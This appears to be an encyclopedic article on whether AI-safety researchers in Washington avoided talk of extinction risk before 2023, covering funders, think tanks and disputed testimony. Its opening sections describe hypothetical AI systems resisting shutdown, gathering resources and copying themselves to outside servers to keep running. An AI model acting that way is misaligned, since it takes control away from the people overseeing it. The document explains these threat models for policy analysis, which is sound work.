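# Avoidance of existential-risk language in Washington AI policy work before 2023

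## Who worked on AI risk in Washington before 2023, and what worried them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. From about 2016, a small number of people who took this risk seriously began working on AI policy in Washington, D.C., in think tanks, federal agencies and congressional offices. According to later testimony, much of it from critics of the practice, they seldom mentioned extinction to the officials they advised. Instead, they based their arguments on national security, competition with China, accidents and misuse. This caution began to ease in the spring of 2023, when prominent AI scientists and company heads started warning publicly of extinction. People in the field still disagree about whether the caution protected their credibility, delayed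 official attention to the danger that most worried them, or both.

### The argument for extinction risk

The best-known version of the argument is in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In outline it goes like this:

1. Engineers may one day build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do roughly the full range of human mental work. AI research is itself mental work, so such systems could help to build better ones, perhaps up to superintelligence: AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field.
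2. Nobody knows how to write human values down precisely, or how to train them into a machine reliably. A system may therefore end up pursuing something close to what its makers wanted, but not the same.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and no interruptions. A system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to gather resources and to resist shutdown, without any malice.
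4. If the system is much more capable than the people overseeing it, they may be unable to correct or stop it.
5. A system with that much power and no regard for human survival could kill everyone, either to prevent interference or as a side effect of using the resources people live on.

How alarming this looks depends a good deal on two further beliefs: that matching a powerful system's goals to human values is an extremely hard technical problem, and that AI progress will at some point speed up sharply, leaving little time to learn from mistakes. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces both beliefs to the first organizations in the field. The usual analogy for such a speedup is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which went from playing Go poorly to playing well beyond world champions in a few dozen hours of training. Some of the early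 researchers thought the same could happen across all human tasks at once. The funders and scientists who came to lead the field after 2015 expected more gradual progress and thought the technical problems were more tractable.

Many of the people who moved into policy reasoned that even a small chance of human extinction justified a serious effort to prevent it, because extinction would mean losing all future generations. Some had a single rogue system in mind, while others worried that several systems interacting badly, or obedient systems in the wrong hands, could threaten human survival. Critics have called these concerns speculative, and Campos and Schiff report the complaint that only a minority of the early researchers had a background in technical AI research.

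### Kinds of risk

The terms "extinction" and "catastrophe" describe the size of a harm, while "loss of control", "accident" and "misuse" describe how it comes about.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | Everyone dies | A superintelligent system releases a pathogen that leaves no survivors |
| Catastrophic risk | Very large harm, such as mass deaths, that may fall far short of extinction | An AI-aided attack on power grids kills hundreds of thousands of people, and society recovers |
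| Loss of control | AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people can no longer correct or stop | A system copies itself to outside servers and keeps running after its operators try to shut it down |
| Accident risk | AI systems fail, or behave in ways nobody intended, and cause harm | A self-driving car misreads the road and hits a pedestrian |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to do harm | A criminal fakes an executive's voice to trick staff into transferring money |

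Existential risk is slightly wider than extinction risk, because it also includes outcomes that people survive, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, February 2019) said that AI policy discussions had come to divide risks mainly into accidents and misuse, and argued that this division was too narrow. One of its examples was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The crash looked at first like a failure of machine vision, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. The article, which does not mention extinction, proposed a "structural" category for such harms, in which competitive pressure pushes competent people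 into risky choices.

Loss of control fits awkwardly into any such scheme. In one sense it is an accident, since nobody intends it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report lists it under "malfunctions", next to ordinary reliability problems, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. An official who hears a warning about AI "accidents" therefore can't tell from the word alone whether the speaker means car crashes or human extinction.

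### The people and their funders

The worry reached Washington from two places, the San Francisco Bay Area and Oxford. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organization now known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and it later moved to the Bay Area. He first wanted to speed up the arrival of AGI, but in 2005 he turned to countering its dangers. A community of self-described rationalists grew up around him and the blog LessWrong. At Oxford, Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute to study existential risks of every kind. The institute also housed a center on AI governance led by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, whose research agenda for the group included the political dynamics between firms, governments, researchers and the public.

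Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, connected the two. A group of Oxford academics named it in 2011. It is probably best known for supporting cheap, well-tested health programs in poor countries, such as malaria prevention. Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* explained in March 2019 that the same reasoning led some members to AI, because a donation with even a slight chance of averting a disaster for many generations may have a very large expected value.

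Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a grantmaker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, had once regarded AI risk as "a strange preoccupation" of effective altruists. He changed his mind, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy made the subject a priority. Its staff judged causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. They were confident that AI risk was important and neglected and much less sure that it was tractable, but they accepted that most grants might fail if a few succeeded on a large scale. By early 2019 Open Philanthropy had given over $110 million to the field, compared with more than $327 million to global health and development. By 2023, Campos and Schiff report, the AI total had reached $330 million.

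Half of the 2019 figure was a single $55 million grant for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy told Inside Philanthropy that he and his colleagues had noticed "a lot of demand for advice about AI policy in D.C." People moved between the Oxford and Georgetown groups. Remco Zwetsloot held posts at both when he wrote with Dafoe in 2019, and Carrick Flynn did research at both before he ran for Congress in 2022. Flynn lost his primary with about half the winner's votes, according to *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power*, an essay on the movement's online forum.

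Fellowships also brought people into Washington AI policy. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* offered training and full funding for 6 or 12 months in an executive office, a congressional office or a think tank, with the first placements in 2022. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started with Open Philanthropy funding, ran a similar program. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* reported placements in Senate offices, congressional committees, the Defense Department, the RAND Corporation and the Brookings Institution. Receiving a grant or fellowship does not prove that someone was a safety-motivated researcher, meaning someone who entered AI policy mainly to reduce catastrophic or existential risk.

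The fullest public statement of what these people hoped to do in government is *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised July 2023), a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization within effective altruism. 80,000 Hours worried most about a "race to the bottom", in which companies or countries neglect safety to get ahead of each other. It argued that governments could start or prevent such a race, and that elected officials, being generalists, rely heavily on specialists for both priorities and details. It saw potential room for hundreds of people to build the relevant expertise. It also recommended working on current AI issues to build trust and working relationships before taking on the harder problems of advanced systems.

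The group probably had little reach in Congress. In spring 2023 a researcher writing as Orpheus, who worked at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, asked around among people in AI governance before meeting congressional staff. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, reports that the vast majority had never spoken to a staffer, and that the few who had did not discuss AI risk. This is one person's circle of contacts, perhaps 10 to 20 people, but it suggests that extinction went unmentioned on Capitol Hill before 2023 partly because hardly anyone in the group was talking to staffers.

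### How officials take in advice

A member of Congress relies on a small staff. The chief of staff runs the office, the legislative director oversees policy, and legislative assistants each handle several subjects at once. Congressional committees have more specialized staff. Congress once had its own technical agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, with about 200 employees, but defunded it in 1995. *Building a 21st Century Congress*, a 2019 study from Harvard's Belfer Center that drew on more than 140 people in and around Congress, found that Congress had plenty of advice available but too little capacity to absorb it. Current and former staffers said the best outside material was short, timely, consistently available and written for its reader.

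Orpheus learned much the same from 50 to 70 meetings with staffers in May and June 2023. A typical staffer had roughly 100 priorities. Many asked whether Orpheus had draft legislation, and a one-page summary worked better than the 20-page paper Orpheus had helped write. Only about one office in ten was considering a leading role in an AI bill.

Congress also tends to act after something has gone wrong. The Belfer Center lists catastrophic events, such as Hurricane Katrina, among the main reasons members seek technical advice. An adviser who warns of human extinction can't point to a past example, so he or she has to ask members to trust an argument.

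Congressional staffers with no time to check a claim judge the person who makes it, often by asking friends of friends. Sheril Kirshenbaum, a biologist who became a Senate staffer, interviewed 30 chiefs of staff, legislative directors and legislative assistants for *“R&D” Means Something Different on Capitol Hill* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025). Nearly all put party leaders, committee staff and lobbyists ahead of universities, think tanks and nonprofits as sources of information. None would call a scientist first with a question about science. "My whole day is people coming in telling me that they have a crisis," one legislative assistant told her, estimating that 95 percent of them were not telling the truth.

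Reputation matters so much because it substitutes for that missing check. It also builds slowly. The scientists who most influenced Kirshenbaum's interviewees had kept in touch over years and with both parties, and weren't necessarily the most famous. Her interviews came after the period at issue and concerned science in general, but the habits she describes are old, and a newcomer with an alarming claim about AI would have encountered them in 2018 too.

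Fellows in congressional offices find it easier than regular staff to bring science into policy, according to *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence based policymaking* (Evidence & Policy, 2024). But like regular staff, they use science more often to support positions the office has already taken than to address open questions.

Executive agencies run programs for years and want deep technical knowledge throughout, whereas Congress wants it briefly, while it is considering a bill. "When people want deep expertise, they go to the executive branch," a former congressional staffer told the Belfer Center's researchers. The White House is faster and more political than the agencies. Dean Ball, who advised it on AI until August 2025, writes in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What It's Like to Work at the White House* (2025) that it comprises several separate bodies,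 including the National Security Council, the Office of Management and Budget and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He writes in the full essay that an adviser's day there can change without warning once the president takes an interest in a subject.

Paul Avey and Michael Desch surveyed current and former national security policymakers and found that they regularly follow academic work on security for its substance, though the results cast doubt on how relevant the most scientific methods are to them, according to a summary from the Center for Political Studies (2018) at the University of Michigan. In a later comment on the 2023 meetings, Orpheus described these officials' standard playbook for dangerous technology, which holds that the United States must lead in developing it because the main threat is an adversary who gets there first. A warning about China fits that playbook,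 but a warning that the American system itself might escape control does not.

### Timeline, 2014 to May 2023

- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 2015: Elon Musk gives $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and helps to found OpenAI.
- 2016: Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a funding priority.
- 2018: Congress creates the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.
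- Early 2019: CSET opens at Georgetown with $55 million from Open Philanthropy.
- 2021: Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff found a rival company, Anthropic.
- July 2021: CSET publishes Arnold and Toner (2021), *AI Accidents*, a policy brief on accident risk.
- 2022: Open Philanthropy's first technology policy fellows start work in Washington.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development.
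- Early May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, announces that he has left Google and warns about the technology's risks.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement ranking extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

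## What the norm of caution was, and the evidence that it existed

The norm of caution was an informal expectation among safety-motivated researchers that one should not lead with extinction, or dwell on it, when dealing with officials. People who describe it talk about advice, requests and habits rather than a written rule. Their descriptions run together four practices that need separate evidence:

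1. Not raising extinction. An adviser briefs an official on AI and leaves the subject out.
2. Putting another argument first. An adviser wants a policy mainly because of extinction risk, but recommends it as a defense against terrorists or a way to stay ahead of China.
3. Giving a vague answer when asked. An official asks how likely a catastrophe is, and the adviser answers less definitely than he or she could.
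4. Urging others to stay quiet. A researcher asks colleagues not to talk about extinction to journalists or officials.

A norm requires some pressure from other people. If a hundred advisers each avoided existential risk for private reasons, they would share a habit but hardly a norm. The case that a norm existed therefore depends heavily on the evidence that researchers urged each other to stay quiet, which is weaker than the evidence that they talked about other things.

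### Talking about something else

*Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a LessWrong dialogue from November 2023, gave an unusually full account of the practice. The speakers were Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Olivia Jimenez (OliviaJ), who had moved to Washington after about half a year at Conjecture, an AI safety company. They were responding to a recent post in which Conjecture accused many people in the field of lying about their beliefs. Jimenez said that she used to have a very similar complaint, but that living in Washington had made her more sympathetic to the people who worked with government.

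Her evidence is valuable because part of it is about her own conduct. She found existential risk hard to bring up because the ideas take a long time to explain and are many steps of argument away from the policies she was recommending. She was often tempted to mention her motive briefly and then "focus on whatever's inferentially closest and still true", meaning whatever needed the fewest steps. The usual choices were misuse by foreign adversaries and terrorists, and the help that AI might soon give to people building biological weapons or attacking computer networks. She was speaking in late 2023, after ChatGPT and the public warnings had made the subject easier to raise, so advisers probably felt the temptation at least as strongly in 2019.

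Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also described this caution, as an outsider. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, he wrote that the two of them had spent years watching friends in policy "shop around problems like ChatGPT-enabled bioterrorists". The example mostly dates his account to after ChatGPT's release. Soares had also been at dinners where people worried about AI brought up terrorists, and an elected official replied that he feared something much worse, that AI systems would improve themselves, reach superintelligence and wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

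Soares told a very similar story in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, also from 2025. In that account, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest claim they made was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official's reply is almost the same in both accounts, so they probably describe one dinner and should count as one piece of evidence. Soares says he began speaking to elected officials in mid-2023, so this episode also falls after the period at issue. It still shows people holding back in front of an official who was already worried.

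Some people who make this choice defend it openly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told lawmakers that long-term risks were too abstract and distant to handle easily through policy, and that "it may be best to approach them indirectly by addressing more imminent risks". Rob Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI for 13 years and handles its communications, quoted the passage in 2026 as an example of misleading officials. He objected that nobody who expected advanced AI as soon as Amodei did could fairly call its dangers distant. Amodei's reasons as the head of an AI company may differ from a think-tank researcher's, but he presented the indirect approach as a considered policy and explained it to the officials themselves.

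Another defender of caution is known only through a critic, Soares. Soares had advised friends drafting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, to be much more explicit about extinction. The bill passed in a weakened form and the governor vetoed it. In the story MIRI published, one of the drafters concluded that the advice had been "dead wrong", because even the mild version had proved slightly too controversial. Soares drew the opposite lesson from the veto. The bill came after 2023 and had nothing to do with Washington, but the exchange shows that people were arguing about how much to say about extinction, not merely forgetting to mention it.

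Documents from before 2023 are consistent with this testimony, but they don't show anyone's motives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left extinction out of their 2019 article, although both had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The 80,000 Hours guide to Washington careers recommended starting with current AI issues to build trust. Readers could follow that advice without concealing anything, but they would have spent their early careers talking to officials about something other than their reason for being there.

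### Vague answers

There is much less evidence for vague answers. The only person Habryka named as an example was Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. According to Habryka, Matheny answered "I don't know" when a senator asked how likely apocalyptic risks from AI were and how soon they might come. Matheny may have been avoiding the question or may not have known the answer.

Jimenez described something milder and apparently more common. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, she sketched a typical statement from people in AI governance, which said that AI has immense potential and immense risks, that China might misuse it or it might get out of control, and that policy should therefore balance innovation with safety. She would not call this lying, but she complained that it doesn't sound like someone who thinks everybody might die. An official who heard it would learn that loss of control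 was possible, but not that the speaker was deeply worried about it. She also disliked it when people spoke of "some chance of catastrophe" while privately thinking catastrophe overwhelmingly likely, though she presented this as something governance people might do and did not identify anyone she had seen doing it.

Bensinger made a related complaint about Amodei, who said in an on-stage interview that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". The probability is precise but the outcome is vague, and Bensinger argued that nobody outside the field would know that it could include most of humanity dying. This example is also recent, and Amodei was answering an interviewer rather than addressing lawmakers.

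### Requests to stay quiet

In spring 2023, during an argument on LessWrong about whether the world had been deceived over AI risk, one commenter wrote that many effective altruists and rationalists, MIRI among them, had for years made a "conscious effort" to stop AI risk from turning into a prominent political issue. The remark is close to an admission, since the commenter spoke of "our community". But it doesn't show that people avoided the subject with officials, since they could have kept it out of campaigns and headlines while discussing it frankly in private briefings. The commenter added that the effort might have been partly meant to avoid alienating machine-learning researchers, in which case officials were not the audience that mattered.

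Habryka claimed more broadly that, over the previous five years or so, governance people had usually been the "loudest voices that tried to get people to talk less about existential risk". By his account, they also told others to stay out of the media and not to approach high-stakes people, for fear of looking foolish and making later outreach harder. He was well placed to hear such requests because he ran LessWrong and had helped decide grants at the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on existential risk. But he did not name anyone who made the requests or quote any of them. He called his wider account of their effects "just one story" and offered others, including one in which officials would have laughed at anyone who raised the subject before ChatGPT.

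Jimenez partly supported Habryka. When he spoke of people who "finally" said publicly that they were worried, she replied that the governance people probably wouldn't have done so at that time if nobody else had. She disliked asking everyone to be quiet for fear of poisoning the well, and treated it as a familiar practice, but she was less sure that it had been a mistake. They agreed more about what people in governance had done than about whether speaking out earlier would have worked.

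Soares reports gentler pressure. He has urged people in policy to speak plainly "for a few years now", and in 2025 he wrote that they regularly told him he was an idealist who could not face a trade-off between honesty and effectiveness. This is first-hand evidence that people in the field argue for caution, but not that anyone told him to be silent. MIRI was not silent by then.

MIRI's change of strategy may also be evidence of the norm. In 2023 it turned toward policy and toward communications that could "help normalize discussion" of neglected considerations, according to its strategy update (MIRI, 2024). MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called broad public communication and policy change its new top priority. An organization that needs to normalize a discussion presumably thinks people have been avoiding it. But MIRI said it changed strategy because it had become more pessimistic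 about solving the technical problem in time and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt AI development. This explanation does not amount to an admission that MIRI itself had been keeping quiet.

Bensinger says that MIRI did restrain its public messages for two decades, but because its staff feared that vivid talk about the power of AI would speed up the race to build it. He called this restraint one of the most annoying constraints on everything he had written. An outside observer could not have distinguished a researcher who kept quiet for that reason from one who was protecting a reputation with Congress.

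Bensinger has also made the most sweeping accusation, which he later narrowed. In 2026 he said that various people in and around Open Philanthropy had contributed to a "culture of caginess, soft-pedaling, and trying-to-sound-reassuringly-mundane". He first claimed they believed that everyone worried about AI should coordinate to play down their concerns. After objections, he explained that he had worded this to bring out its flaws and did not expect the people he was describing to endorse it. He apologized for seeming to criticize all of Open Philanthropy's past and present staff, and for giving the impression that he was relying mainly on first-hand conversations. He remained uncertain how to divide the blame among Open Philanthropy, Oxford and MIRI's own circle.

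Others in that dispute gave conflicting accounts. The blogger Scott Alexander thought Open Philanthropy had simply been careful about how it phrased things in public. A researcher who talked regularly with its AI staff had never felt any pressure from them to play down his concerns. Another participant recalled one of those staff members making roughly the kind of statements Bensinger described. When challenged, he put the odds that they existed in writing at 75 percent and offered to look for them, but he did not produce them in the exchange. Much of the case for the norm likewise rests on people's strong memories of the atmosphere at the time, without quotations to support them.

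### How independent the witnesses are

There are fewer independent witnesses than the amount of testimony suggests. Soares, Yudkowsky and Bensinger all belong to MIRI. Habryka runs the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, and the spring 2023 commenter wrote there as an insider. They have read each other for years and all consider the danger high. Most of them also spoke after the public warnings of 2023 had gone better than many people expected, and that hindsight makes past caution look more deliberate and more foolish. Jimenez is the most useful check on them because she had worked in both worlds and sympathized with each.

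Secrecy makes the claim harder to confirm or refute. Habryka wanted someone to write a detailed account of AI policy work in Washington, with names. He thought he was bound by too many confidences to write it freely himself. He and Jimenez both admitted fearing the result, Habryka because it would make him enemies. If researchers did ask each other for silence, they would have left few public traces of it, which would explain why the evidence is thin but doesn't show that they asked.

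Criticism of Washington also came from outside MIRI. A campaigner for Control AI, a group that opposed the AI companies' voluntary safety policies, had spent time in Washington and found it fairly common for people to withhold information strategically, choose a misleading frame on purpose, or avoid talking at all. He conceded that this might sometimes be the best move. But he was describing how people there behaved in general, and he did not tie each habit to extinction.

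### Other explanations

Even without a norm of caution, researchers in Washington might have said little about extinction, perhaps simply because many thought it unlikely. A commenter who had spent about a year and a half there, and knew 10 to 20 people in AI policy fairly well and perhaps 100 slightly, estimated that these people put the chance of extinction at 0.5 to 10 percent. The usual figure on LessWrong was 30 percent or more. The commenter still considered existential risk a major concern for the Washington group. Their lower odds led them to put more weight on policies that would do good even if humanity was never in danger of extinction, such as restricting China's supply of AI chips.

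This accounts for part of what the critics saw. A colleague's measured language sounds like concealment to someone who thinks extinction is probable, but the colleague may just be less worried. Readers can also underestimate how worried a writer is. Bensinger thought one reviewer of Soares and Yudkowsky's book was fairly relaxed about AI, until a colleague pointed out that the reviewer had called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important". He admitted that he had mostly relied on a short review. If people who follow the debate professionally misjudge each other's beliefs from published text, they probably also misjudge what others leave out.

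Low odds of extinction do not fully explain why people avoided the subject. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.5 percent chance of extinction means 40 million expected deaths, and a 10 percent chance means 800 million. Many of the people who moved into policy had reasoned that a small chance was enough to justify their careers. Someone who took a job because of a 2 percent risk, but never mentioned that risk to the officials they advised, had some reason other than low odds for staying silent.

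Sincere worry about other dangers is harder to rule out. A warning about AI-assisted biological weapons is a substitute argument only if the speaker mainly fears something else, which an outsider can't tell from the warning. Some people in the field had always worried about obedient systems in the wrong hands. One forum commenter also passed on a rumor that leading figures in Open Philanthropy's policy circle had been quite hawkish on China for many years. If it is true, their arguments about competition with China were sincere. Jimenez's case is different only because she stated her motive.

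Ordinary division of labor may also explain some of the silence. The Washington commenter's acquaintances mostly had normal-looking jobs in think tanks and government. A fellow in a Senate office works on what the senator wants, and a chip analyst writes about chips. Jimenez herself wanted researchers to be free to work without constantly posting their beliefs. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* also suggested that a movement might need some people working quietly inside institutions and others campaigning outside, in which case each group would look wrong to the other.

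Some of the silence came from a shortage of people to speak, as Orpheus found among acquaintances in AI governance, and funders may have contributed to this. In August 2022, weeatquince (2022) complained in *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* that the fund said it wanted to support policy advocacy but seemed to do so very rarely or never. The post cited only one grant for influencing policy, which weeatquince had received in 2019 for an existing project. The fund replied that it had made three grants in the past year to projects that dealt with policymakers, and it pointed to the risk of pushing harmful policies. This exchange is one of the few pieces of evidence from before the argument over honesty, but it concerns who received money, not what they were allowed to say, and it was not specific to Washington. Even so, it shows that some people worried in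 2022 that caution about doing harm was keeping researchers away from government.

Extinction risk is also hard to explain in a short meeting. Habryka, who otherwise criticized the governance people harshly, fully sympathized with them on this. When he described his own work to contractors or donors, they tended to mistake it for something familiar, such as AI ethics, psychology or a web startup. He gave a shorter explanation without anyone urging him to.

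All of these explanations predict that advisers would seldom raise extinction, and most predict that they would talk about misuse or China instead. None gives an adviser much reason to ask other people to keep quiet. A chip analyst who is busy and thinks extinction is unlikely can ignore what Yudkowsky tells a magazine. Habryka is the main witness to such requests, and if he is right about them, habit and honest disagreement don't fully explain the caution. The most defensible reading is that many advisers put other arguments first, for mixed reasons, and that some influential people also discouraged open talk of extinction. How many did so and how hard they pressed is unknown.

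### Public warnings before 2023

Officials could hear about extinction from people other than the policy researchers. Bill Gates voiced concern about AI in 2015, Elon Musk warned a meeting of US governors about it in 2017, and Henry Kissinger voiced concern in 2018. In 2016 President Obama discussed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with *Wired* magazine. That year his administration published a report on AI that cited work from MIRI and Bostrom's institute and described a scenario in which humans end up "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst".

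The report then said that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy", because the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. A 2017 study for the Defense Department by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, said more bluntly that claims of an existential threat from AI seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists.

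Hillary Clinton wrote in her memoir that every visit to Silicon Valley during her campaign left her more alarmed about AI, and that her staff lived in fear that she would bring up "the rise of the robots" at a town hall in Iowa. Her aides thought the subject sounded odd without any prompting from effective altruists.

Most of these speakers were too famous or too senior to need a staffer's good opinion, as one would expect if caution mattered most to people without an established reputation. The LessWrong commenter who described the "conscious effort" also listed many of these episodes, along with a 2021 United Nations report that mentioned existential risk by name, and believed he knew which individuals had helped bring about a fair number of them. He gave the computer scientist Stuart Russell as an example. So some people in the network were raising existential risk with governments before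 2023, while others in it were asking for less talk about it.

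## Security, competition, accidents and misuse as substitute arguments

Think tanks, a federal commission and Congress all published texts on dangerous technology before 2023, and anyone can check which dangers they named. But writers seldom state their greatest fear, so a text alone rarely shows whether its argument is a substitute for a warning about extinction or loss of control. CSET is a useful place to start because its funder published the reasons for creating it.

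### CSET and the reasons for its grant

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the public page for its five-year, $55 million grant of January 2019, lists the award under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Open Philanthropy filed two later grants under the same heading, $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* also lists the August grant. The three grants total about $102 million.

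Georgetown University introduced CSET as a source of nonpartisan analysis on the security implications of AI and other emerging technologies. Jason Matheny, the founding director, said that AI would have "broad effects on security" and that demand for policy analysis had grown much faster than supply. He also mentioned new risks from emerging technologies but did not specify them. Neither he nor the university mentioned AGI or extinction. Muehlhauser (2019), in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, announced the grant the same day in equally plain terms but linked to the full grant page, where an official who wondered why a philanthropist had paid for the center could have quickly found the heading about advanced AI.

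That official still would not have found the word "extinction" on the grant page, where Open Philanthropy wrote of risks from unintended consequences and deliberate misuse and referred readers to its blog for the detailed case. CSET staff reviewed the page before publication. The funder and the think tank described the danger in similarly general language. The main difference was that the funder said it cared about advanced AI and long-term outcomes.

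The choice of staff also suggests a mixture of motives. Open Philanthropy valued Matheny partly because he had run the intelligence community's research agency and had a good reputation among defense and intelligence leaders, whom it consulted privately. It also thought he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies and shared its interest in doing as much good as possible at low cost. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had advised on AI policy at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of the Oxford governance center. But William Hannas had been the lead China science analyst at the CIA's open-source unit, and Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon. Nothing on the grant page suggests that either man joined because he feared extinction. When CSET staff wrote about Chinese research spending, the most likely reason was often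 that the subject itself interested them.

### From military superiority to safety

Open Philanthropy needed a reason for security officials to care about the risks that it cared about. It found one in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report that Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Danzig's argument starts from a goal that his readers already held:

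1. The United States pursues technological superiority over its adversaries, largely because superiority deters them from attacking.
2. Deterrence discourages deliberate attacks. It does nothing to prevent accidents.
3. Complex, opaque and novel technologies will produce accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", meaning behavior of a whole system that nobody could identify by examining its parts. Danzig cited the First World War as an emergent effect of the way countries had adapted to new technology.
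4. Other countries soon acquire the same technologies, and they may spend less on safety. If they accidentally release a pathogen or an AI system, Americans may suffer too.
5. The pursuit of superiority therefore tends to increase the risk of losing control, even if the United States stays ahead.

Danzig concluded that superiority is not the same as security. He asked the military to prepare for accidents as seriously as for attacks, to design systems that fail less destructively, and to work with opponents on reporting systems, shared controls and treaties. He did not ask it to give up superiority, which it would probably have refused to discuss. He expected the benefit of keeping "humans in the loop" to be small and to decline.

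Open Philanthropy paid for outreach about Danzig's report and adopted its central point in the case for CSET. It wrote that some of the most important risks from advanced AI were accidents or emergent effects, such as arms races or a country striking first because it feared losing its weapons. It added that policymakers who single-mindedly pursued superiority could make these risks much worse.

Danzig's argument suited Washington because he could point to experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks, and officials could accept every step without believing that AGI was possible. But because the argument did not depend on AGI, they learned nothing from it about what a superintelligent system might do.

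Even the phrase "loss of control", in the subtitle of Danzig's report, had a different meaning. Danzig wrote that the national security establishment would "lose control of what it creates", and his examples included pathogens, computer viruses and radiation. His executive summary does not describe a system that stops people from correcting it. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, likewise listed loss of human control and faster warfare as risks of military competition. Security officials could have read about loss of control for years without encountering the scenario in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

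### The wording of four documents

Four texts written between 2020 and 2022 are especially useful for a close reading, because their authors had very different relationships to the field.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. In September 2020, the research and advocacy groups Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Future of Life Institute and Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence advised it in *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies*. The commission published *The Final Report* in March 2021, and Arnold and Toner published their CSET brief on AI accidents that July. Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* in June 2022, and Congress passed a revised version that December.

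| Text | AGI | Loss of control | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three groups' comment: introduction and first set of recommendations | No | A clause on "misalignment between AI objective functions and human goals" as a cause of system failures | No |
| The commission's final report: introductory essay on AI and summary of the chapter on reliability | One heading, "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence" | Only as a need to monitor systems and fix flaws before they cause "inadvertent disasters" | No |
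| Arnold and Toner: main text | No | A sentence saying that a system might "actively resist being controlled" | No |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act: definitions, as introduced and as enacted | No; AI would fall under "emerging technologies" | No, apart from "accidental threats" | Yes, in the definition of existential risk |

The joint comment is the strongest evidence of substitution among the four, because the groups' missions were public. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute described its purpose as confronting "humanity's gravest threats", and the Berkeley center worked on making AI "provably beneficial". Yet they and the Future of Life Institute opened by arguing that great-power competition could not be the only concern of national security. They then discussed pandemics, climate change, failures in complex systems, autonomous weapons and political instability. They listed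 misalignment last among three ways AI might fail inside a power grid or a nuclear command system, after internal malfunctions and unexpected interactions. As a remedy, they proposed having AI in such systems monitor for anomalies and alert the staff.

Their first three recommendations were new AI posts at the National Security Council, an executive order on autonomous weapons, and more money for AI research on pandemics and climate change. The groups may well have wanted all of these for their own sake, since pandemics and climate change are also on most lists of global catastrophic risks. But a commissioner reading these pages would not have guessed that anyone involved feared AI might end humanity. Five years later the Future of Life Institute was more direct. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), it helped convene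 a forum inside the Capitol in September 2025 on the global risks of advanced AI, including the prospect of AGI.

The commission had less reason to write about extinction, because Congress had asked it how to advance AI for national security. It called its answer a strategy for "winning the artificial intelligence era". In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work warned that Americans had not yet grappled with how deeply AI would affect their economy, security and welfare. Most of the report's arguments about competition were presumably sincere, and Matheny's role as a commissioner doesn't make it a product of safety-motivated researchers.

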